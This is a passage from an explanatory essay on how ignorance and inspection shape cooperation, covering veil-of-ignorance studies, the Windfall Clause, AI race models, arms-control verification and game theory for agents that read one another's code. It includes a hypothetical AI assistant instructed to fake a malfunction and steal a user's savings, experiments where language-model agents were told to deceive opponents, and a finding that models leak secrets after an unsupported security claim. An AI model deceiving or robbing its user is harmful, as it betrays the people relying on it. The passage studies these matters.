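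Of the 81 groups that chose freely, about 78 percent chose a guaranteed minimum income, ten chose to maximise the average income, and one chose to maximise the lowest. All 76 groups that needed a unanimous decision and had no time limit reached one. The groups agreed less about how high the minimum should be. It averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities and $19,700 in Warsaw.

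Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the students rejected both philosophers' principles. The evidence against Rawls is much stronger than the evidence against Harsanyi, who wanted to maximise average utility, not average income. Harsanyi's cautious chooser picks B in the table, and so would a group that set a minimum of 15 and then maximised the average.

Imagining a veil can also change people's moral judgements. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested this with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a real donation to charity and a policy for self-driving cars. In the car experiment, 735 subjects considered a vehicle that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Some first said what they would want, for purely selfish reasons, if they had a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger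 and a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian. Others did the same with the odds reversed. Everyone then judged whether manufacturers may program cars to save the larger number. The first group, who had imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, were more favourable, so working through probabilities can't explain the whole effect.

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old arrived first. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect 27.5 more years if the younger one gets the ventilator, and 7.5 if the older one does. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 people, those who first imagined having these odds were more willing to save the younger patient. Older subjects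 opposed this choice without the exercise but supported it after doing the exercise.

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their findings as further support for consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. But the exercise tells people to assume equal odds, as Harsanyi did, so their answers can't show that this assumption is right. The dilemmas also do little to distinguish Harsanyi's view from Rawls's. Somebody dies whatever the car does, so judging only by the worst outcome gives no guidance. In the hospital dilemma, dying at 25 is arguably worse than dying at 65, so concern for the worst off also favours the younger patient.

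### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the two views against each other in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. In five online studies with 2,508 people, each participant joined a group that harvested trees from fields of unequal quality. An AI assistant could either help the members with the poorest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

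In four of the studies, the odds that people behind the veil would help the worst off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high as for people who knew their field. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer significant. In the first study, mentions of fairness predicted choices far better than attitudes to risk did, although participants explained their choices only after making them.

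These results are consistent with the students' preference for a guaranteed minimum, because the harvesters could not choose that compromise. If the table contained only A and C, some people who prefer B would choose C.

The researchers also tested whether people would keep their principle once they knew their position. After the harvest, they assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle he or she would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a good field and would gain by switching. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had originally chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field, only 29 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil and 33 percent of those who had known their field kept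 theirs.

This fits Rawls's idea that people find some bargains easier to keep than others. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle. The study shows that many people still approve of a rule after it starts to disadvantage them, but not that they would accept a loss to keep it.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed using real ignorance to share the gains from AI. Companies would sign a binding promise, before any of them had a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate part of any they earned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*.

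In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's economic output. It owes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

The promise was cheap when a company was unlikely to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues gave a company a 1 percent chance of reaching this level by 2060 and paying the same sum every year forever. They put the present value of the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They reduced the cost by a tenth for each year of delay, whereas the more usual method of dividing by 1.1 each year gives about $1.1 billion. By the same method, a company with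 a 20 percent chance of starting to pay in five years would face an expected cost of about $670 billion.

American law also makes early signing easier, because courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they made it. In an earlier version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) compare the clause to share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been an absurd amount for such a small company to pay, but granting them was reasonable when nobody knew what they would be worth.

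Each farmer signs the contract because he may be the one who needs help, but under the clause, a company that fails to earn a windfall gets nothing special from a rival that succeeds. Ignorance lowers the expected cost of the promise without giving the company a reason to make it. The proposal therefore relies on other benefits of signing, such as public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize the profits. Companies would also be most willing to sign if they had almost no chance of ever paying, but their promises would then be worth the least.

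### Holding the winner to the promise

A company that owed $488 billion a year could profitably spend tens of billions to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways it might try. If it moved profits to a subsidiary, the clause could count the profits of the whole corporate group. Paying shareholders first would be illegal, because dividends must come from what remains after debts. If it sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to make small payments well before any windfall, partly so that no company can later deny that it meant to be bound. They expect other loopholes remain, and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

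Legal systems may also treat the promise differently. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is part of a series meant to examine the promise in seven jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

No major AI company is known to have signed. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest first, but someone would still need to fund it.

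OpenAI made the most similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of them and a right to more if the share price rises enough. This may suit the nonprofit if profits are moderate, but investors can keep far more in the extreme case the cap was designed for. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after negotiating conditions. The cap had cost investors little when huge profits seemed remote, and OpenAI dropped it once such profits had become easier to imagine.

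The ignorance the clause relied on has only partly gone. A handful of companies now lead the field, and each has reason to put its chance of a windfall well above 1 percent. They still don't know which of them will earn one, if any does, or whether competition will pass most of the gains to customers. The leaders could still sign a joint promise before learning who will have to pay, but each would be giving up much more than in 2020. Whether they would sign also depends on what they know about one another's progress.

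A tax doesn't need the companies' consent, so a government can impose one after the winners are known. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". But taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, and O'Keefe and colleagues favoured a clause partly because it could send money to people anywhere.

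## What rivals know about each other in arms and technology races

AI companies might promise to share a windfall before anyone knows who will earn it, but they are also racing one another. Each company's caution depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that it can become more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other.

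### Trading safety for speed

In their model, each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's technology then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

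Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows any abilities, even its own. Both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.99 would win about 50.5 percent of races instead of 50, but 1 percent of its wins would end in disaster, so it would gain nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

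If each team knows only its own ability, it sets its safety at half that ability. A strong team can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak one has little chance of winning unless it takes fewer precautions. If both abilities are public, only the gap between them matters. The team behind would give up all its precautions to win, since losing is as bad for it as a disaster, so a team that leads by 0.2 can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without falling behind.

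| Abilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.7 | 5% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing, 33 percent if each knows only its own ability, and 42 percent if both abilities are public. A team's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0.29. The race also endangers outsiders, whereas the forecast benefited the ice cream sellers' customers.

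If each team knows only its own ability, the race is very dangerous only when both teams are weak, but if abilities are public, it is dangerous whenever the teams are close, which happens more often. A team that knows the gap can limit its safety cuts to close races, where they decide the result. Doubling µ to 4, which makes ability matter more, lowers the risk to 8 percent with private knowledge but only to 23 percent with public knowledge.

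Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger rises with knowledge, but their formulas allow exceptions. If *e* is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 56 percent with private knowledge and 42 percent with public knowledge. Knowing nothing is still the safest, though it protects less when more teams compete. With five teams in the first example, the risk is 60 percent with no knowledge and 67 percent with either private or public knowledge.

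### When luck matters

The best score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version, a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of races if *m* is 2, 77 percent if it is 6 and 98 percent if it is 20.

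In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Luck reduces what a team can gain by cutting corners, and rivals who know they are level become much more careful in response. With private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak teams that fear they are behind, and luck changes their behaviour less. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one, and with these values of enmity and µ, the risks under public and private knowledge become almost equal, at about 49 percent.

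Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits early research, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This advice is hard to follow in full, because rivals can't forget what they learned during the open stage.

### Races that can slow down

In both models, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is higher they can keep to the pace of safety research, because pulling ahead would make the rival race to catch up.

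Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm can hide new capabilities for six months before deploying them. If it races in secret during those six months, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything. The workshop partners had the same problem when they saw each other's exact conduct only every four weeks.

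*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a race in which, when the risk of disaster is high, each firm would stop if and only if the other did. If neither firm can reliably see whether the other has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will give up first.

Openness can also give rivals something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. Knowing that the gap is wide doesn't always calm a race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, moderately hostile laggards leave a risky technology alone unless they catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

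### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals who agree to hold back need a way to check on each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections good enough to prove compliance often expose other secrets too. They reject the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that states fear secret cheating, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

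Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating can also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has promised not to arm. It would gain 30 by arming undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it, so it keeps its promise only if they would catch it at least 60 percent of the time. But the inspectors also learn where its defences are weak. The deal is worth 25 to the other side, while an attack would be worth 50 if its inspectors saw everything and proportionately less if they saw less. The other side will therefore keep the peace only if its inspectors catch at most 50 percent of cheating, so no level of inspection satisfies both conditions. If an attack based on full inspection were worth only 30, any detection rate between 60 and 83 percent would satisfy both.

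Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which inspectors would have had to check. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and British ministers feared that France would lose faith in it after seeing how weak Britain's forces were. This ignorance was one-sided, and it left France trusting a promise that Britain might have been unable to keep.

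In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two countries banned land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after they found a less revealing way to verify the ban. Inspectors had access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

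The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of exposure did not necessarily cause all of it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must want a deal before the problem of checking it arises. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make an agreement possible.

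### Worst-case guesses

When a state refuses inspection, its rivals may assume the worst. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. He feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

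Coe and Vaynman believe there would have been no war if Iraq could have safely opened up to inspectors. This assumes that fear of the weapons was the main reason for the invasion. A neutral inspector could in principle have solved the problem by reporting only whether Iraq was complying. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Iraq had good reason to distrust inspectors.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a different mistake in 1957 when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build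 more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistaken estimate can't explain most of the build-up.

They also give examples in which secrecy seems to have helped. The Americans learned that they were narrowly behind when the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, and this set off the space race. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to do the same. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since many other things differed between them.

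### Violations that enforcers keep quiet

When a state discovers that another is breaking an agreed rule, publicity can help to organise punishment. But *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) describes two ways publicity can also spread the violation. Neighbours may arm because they now face a known threat, and states further away may conclude that cheating is common and would do little harm to their reputations. An enforcer therefore has a reason to keep quiet if it can't make the violator stop and expects publicity to lead others to break the rule too.

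For example, suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a state is building a bomb and that nobody can stop it. Its neighbour will build one too if it thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If the enforcer announces what it finds, the neighbour arms 25 percent of the time. If the enforcer always keeps quiet, the neighbour still sees a 25 percent risk and never arms. But if the enforcer kept quiet, a more nervous neighbour, who would arm at a risk of 20 percent, would arm every time, even when there was no bomb.

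Carnegie and Carson examined 13 cases of secret nuclear programmes active after 1967. The United States hid what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case, American officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that other countries would respond with their own. In the other eight, the United States shared its information, sometimes through quiet talks or leaks. For instance, it thought it could stop South Korea's programme, which was suspended in 1976 under American pressure.

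In 1969 the United States and Israel agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The *New York Times* reported the following year that American officials believed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one, but they still hoped the lack of confirmation would restrain other countries.

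The documents are good evidence of what officials believed, but they can't show that publicity would have spread nuclear weapons. Concealment also damaged trust in the rule. After the 1991 Gulf War, other governments discovered how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced and that the United States had hidden what it knew. They later gave international inspectors stronger powers, and Carnegie and Carson think they did so partly because they feared further concealment.

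### Checking on AI developers

Recent proposals for international agreements on AI face Coe and Vaynman's problem. Inspectors who check how a developer trains a model might also learn the developer's algorithms or obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore favours methods that can confirm compliance while keeping such information confidential. These methods must still convince the other side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers letting inspectors watch a developer's own safety tests, but warns that the access they need to be sure they are seeing the right model may be hard to provide without creating security risks.

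Other proposals try to limit how much inspectors see or what they can pass on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of computers, partly because American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a system for checking compliance with the biological weapons ban. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies heavily on satellites and other intelligence that needs no access. Under it, staff who leak secrets would face criminal penalties.

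States could also agree early to make their projects easier to watch from outside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden projects. It suggests, for example, a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. Rivals could then count data centres much as they once counted battleships. But satellite images can't show what the computers inside are doing, so a limit on how developers train their models would still require some access.

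## What software agents lose and gain when they can read one another

By reading one another's code, software agents may be able to learn one another's plans, which rival states can rarely do. Suppose the two workshop partners meet for a single week, so neither can punish the other later. Each sends a program that decides whether he works or shirks. One such program has its sender work if the other program's code is identical to its own, and shirk otherwise. If both partners send this program, both work and each earns 1. If one sends a different program, the other shirks, so the one who switched earns nothing at best. Moshe Tennenholtz described such programs in 2004 and called this a program equilibrium.

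A single extra space in the code would ruin this agreement. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls FairBots, cooperate even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which holds that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The statement "both programs cooperate" therefore meets Löb's condition, so the proof exists and both programs find it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that this still holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is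 high enough.

Programs that condition their actions on each other's code can sustain outcomes in a single interaction that would otherwise require a long relationship. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), these include any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could guarantee himself. But each player must see the code that will actually run. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider players who get only partial information about each other's programs. They prove that if each player can always swap his program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the possible outcomes are the same as if nobody could read any code, at least when players don't choose their programs at random.

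### Paying to simulate a partner

Reading code takes effort, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, which means that before acting, it runs or analyses the other's program to learn what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. An honest assistant would make a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can't tell whether it has, so she leaves her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

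Bobble then shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always be honest. But then she would be tempted to save the fee and trust Bobble blindly, and Bobble would be tempted to steal. In equilibrium each side mixes. If Bobble steals with probability *p*, Alice expects, in thousands of dollars,

25(1 − *p*) − 100*p* if she trusts blindly, and

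25(1 − *p*) − 7 if she simulates.

Alice's two options are equal when *p* is 7 percent, and each then gains her $16,250 on average. She trusts blindly one time in six, so Bobble can expect a sixth of $150,000 by stealing, which is the same $25,000 that it earns honestly.

If simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, Bobble steals *c* percent of the time and Alice gains 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars, so this equilibrium benefits her at any cost below $20,000. She simulates just often enough to make stealing unprofitable, so a lower cost doesn't make her simulate more often. The old outcome is also still an equilibrium. At a cost of $7,000, for example, Alice walks away without paying to simulate if Bobble steals at least 72 percent of the time.

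### A password and a rigged game

Suppose Alice invites Bob to join a business that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Alice could double her money by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail, so she doesn't try. But if she can simulate his choice of password for less than 100, she will do so and take his money. Bob expects this and turns down the business, so both get nothing.

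In a third game, the best cost of simulation is neither zero nor prohibitively high. If Alice agrees to deal with Bob, he can choose either the business or a rigged game in which she has to guess a number he is thinking of. She will almost certainly lose 150 to him in the rigged game unless she simulates him, in which case she will win 150. If simulation is too expensive, Bob chooses the rigged game, so Alice stays away. If it is free, Bob stays away, because Alice would win the rigged game and steal his password in the business. At a cost of 101, simulation costs slightly more than the 100 Alice could steal, but it is still worthwhile as protection against the rigged game. Alice then simulates a quarter of the time and Bob almost always chooses the business. She expects to earn about 100, and he expects about 75.

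Alice's best response to what she learns differs across the three games. Once she knows that Bobble's assistant is honest, her best choice is to trust it, which is what Bobble wants. Once she knows Bob's password, her best choice is to rob him. Kovařík and colleagues consider what would happen if the player who might be simulated could instead announce one action in advance and be bound by it. They prove that if this would leave both players better off than in any equilibrium without simulation, then the game with simulation also has an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Bobble would gladly announce that its assistant is honest, but Bob can't announce his password without giving Alice the means to rob him.

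When one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also harm the simulator, even if it is free and voluntary, just as the ability to see the leader's output hurt the follower firm.

### When only the odds are visible

In all three games, Alice learns exactly what the other side will do, including the result of any random choice. But if a program draws its random numbers later, from a source she can't see, she can learn only the odds. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) found in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this unpredictability can destroy the benefit of simulation.

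Suppose Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If not, it keeps the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn its odds of being honest. The fee is gone whether or not she lends, so after paying it she will lend as long as the robot is honest at least five times in six. Bob therefore has no reason to make it more honest than that. But at those odds Alice only breaks even on the loan, so she would lose the $2,000. She therefore doesn't simulate the robot and refuses the loan, just as she would if she couldn't simulate it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting, this kind of simulation can't produce a new equilibrium that is better for both players.

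Alice does better if she can also trust Bob partially. Suppose she can lend through a safer bank, which halves the profits but limits her loss to $25,000. Bob's robot now has to be honest at least 88 percent of the time to get her full trust, or she will choose the safer bank. At 88 percent, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, which is more than the cost of simulation, and both she and Bob can gain.

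Hidden randomness also solves the password problem. If Bob's program picks the password at random after Alice has inspected the program, she learns only that every password is equally likely, so his money is safe and he can accept her invitation.

### Four arrangements under full inspection

The table covers a population in which every agent can read every other agent's code, memory and data. Nobody has built such a population, so the effects listed are inferences from models of people in the same positions. "Binding code" is code that neither the agent nor its owner can change after others have read it.

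| Arrangement | Mutual ignorance | Inspection alone | Inspection and binding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two farmers who pool their harvests | 140 sacks each | A gamble worth 126.5 | 126.5 if they sign after the forecast, 140 if before |
| Department heads with private advice | 5.25 each | 4.67 each | 6 each |
| Selfish partners in a 100-week workshop | At least 47 weeks of joint work | None | 100 weeks |
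| A courier who leaves parcels sealed | Earns 10 | Earns 0 | Earns 10 |

Insurance is the hardest to restore. Suppose two agents bid for contracts on behalf of their owners, and only one will have a good year. If each can run the other's program and see which of them will do well, the lucky agent has no reason to share. It can get its 200 without anyone's help, so a threat to withhold cooperation won't persuade it to share. The owners could write the agreement into both agents' code before anyone makes a forecast, as the farmers did by signing in spring. This would work for risks that come from outside, such as next year's demand. But if one agent is going to fail because of a flaw in its own code, the flaw has been there from the start, like a genetic mutation, so the owners would have to sign before they built the agents. Two copies of the same program may have nothing to pool, because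 a flaw that ruins one will ruin the other.

The department heads, by contrast, could do better with readable code than with a mediator. Each could send a program that yields if the other program is identical and otherwise insists. If both do this, both programs yield and each head gets 6, while a head who switches to any other program gets at most 2. Critch, Dennis and Russell argue more generally that players who understand each other well enough to reach an ordinary or correlated equilibrium in a one-off game could often reveal enough about themselves to make conditional commitments instead.

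This remedy works only if someone can punish a refusal. The recommender that sent early visitors to untested restaurants had to keep its memory hidden, because a visitor who could read it would refuse to be the tester. Later visitors couldn't punish him, because he would already have eaten.

In the workshop, partners who can see that they are both selfish shirk from the first week, but binding code fully restores cooperation. Each partner can send a program that works every week if the other sends the same program, so both work even in the last week, when reputation gives them no reason to. But the code has to stay fixed. If the owners can replace it in week 99, each partner sees that the other is selfish and can't rely on the code he has read, so cooperation unravels.

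The courier earned trust by leaving parcels sealed. A software courier might be able to identify the valuable parcels from the jeweller's records without touching a seal, and the jeweller would then stop hiring it. But if its code binds it to deliver every parcel whatever the contents, she no longer needs the seal, because the courier is just as reliable when it knows what is inside. Full inspection would also make ignorance a worse excuse. If an agent could have checked without effort whether its choice would hurt someone but didn't, anyone reading its memory could see that it had decided not to check.

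Even so, owners may not want to show their agents' code to strangers. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. But code can be binding without being readable. In the protocol from *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023), someone running an auction, for example, publishes an encrypted commitment to its rules and later gives a zero-knowledge proof that the result followed from them, without ever revealing the rules. An agent could in principle use the same kind of proof to show that its hidden code will keep a promise.

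### Revealing a secret on conditions

Sometimes an agent wants to reveal one fact but can't without exposing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. The figures here are invented. The countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 10. Country B would win 80 percent of the time if its army is strong and 20 percent if it is weak. Country A thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that B is strong.

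A can offer B 70, which even a strong B would accept, or 10, which only a weak B would accept. The low offer gives A an average of 74, compared with 30 for the high offer, so A makes the low offer and has to fight whenever B is strong.

A strong B could prevent the war by letting A's inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point, and a raid there would cost B 30. B would get 70 from the settlement but keep only 40 after the raid, and it expects 70 from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in real arms control.

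DiGiovanni and Clifton suppose that each side hands its decisions to a device that can read the other side's device. B's device reveals B's army only if A's device will accept an agreed division and won't order a raid. Otherwise it reveals nothing and B fights. If the division gives 80 to a strong B and 20 to A, each gets 10 more than it would from a war.

Such devices can provably sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever it privately knows, at least as much as it could expect if all the others worked against it and kept their own secrets. The devices must hide those secrets from any player that breaks the agreement, since the punishment may work only if that player doesn't know them. This result doesn't make late insurance possible, because a farmer who already knows that his field is the good one must still get at least 200.

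The device also has to control everything its owner might do with the information. No country would let a program decide whether its air force may attack. A software agent could come closer to meeting this requirement, but DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked such abilities.

### Sealed hardware and agents that forget

An inventor who shows an idea to an investor can't take it back if the investor refuses to pay. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. The investor could copy anything he saw, so the inventor shows him nothing and gets only 40.

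*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The inventor's agent reveals everything there. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the session. The agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

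Such hardware isn't perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that researchers have extracted secrets from it by, for instance, watching how a program uses memory. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief needs help from more than one. Suppose each provider that joins a theft has an even chance of being detected, and detecting any one of them costs every participant $10 million. A provider acting alone would then have no reason to steal a secret worth less than $10 million. If three providers have to collude, they escape detection only one time in eight and must split the proceeds three ways, so the limit rises to $210 million. An inventor with a more valuable idea could reveal only part of it.

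The agents may also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the investor cap his agent's budget and that the inventor's agent be able to reject a price that is too low. In their model, these two safeguards preserve most of the gains even when the agents often get prices wrong.

Schlegel and Sun explore what else agents could do if, unlike the human courier, they could prove they had forgotten something. An auctioneer who provably forgets the losing bids can't exploit them later. Bargainers who forget earlier offers can't build a reputation for stubbornness, and such reputations can delay deals. But a program can keep a hidden copy of anything it has seen, so a promise to forget is credible only if the hardware enforces it.

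### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do by reading it. The models had to say whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

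In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, each time after seeing the opponent's previous code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive when it helped. The third group tried to exploit opponents most often, and only its agents used feints, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. This suggests that readable code gives some protection against deceit. But all the agents ran on the same model, and a stronger model might write tricks that a weaker one can't spot.

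Other agents have to judge whether it is safe to share private data. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention. They varied the information the models received about the hardware, and another model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| What the model heard | Average disclosure |
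|---|---|
| The hardware isn't sealed | 0.30 |
| The hardware is sealed | 0.45 |
| The hardware is sealed, and a security check passes | 0.47 |
| The hardware is sealed, but a security check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when there was no check. Their reactions to a successful check varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71 percent. On average, an unsupported claim that the hardware was sealed had a much larger effect than a successful check, so a dishonest partner could get secrets out of some models just by making that claim.

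In an earlier experiment, Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They expected sealed negotiations to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspect that the models couldn't tell whether they were protected. Both experiments only simulated the sealed hardware, but they suggest that secure hardware won't be enough if agents don't know when to rely on it.

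### Hiding from other agents and hiding from people

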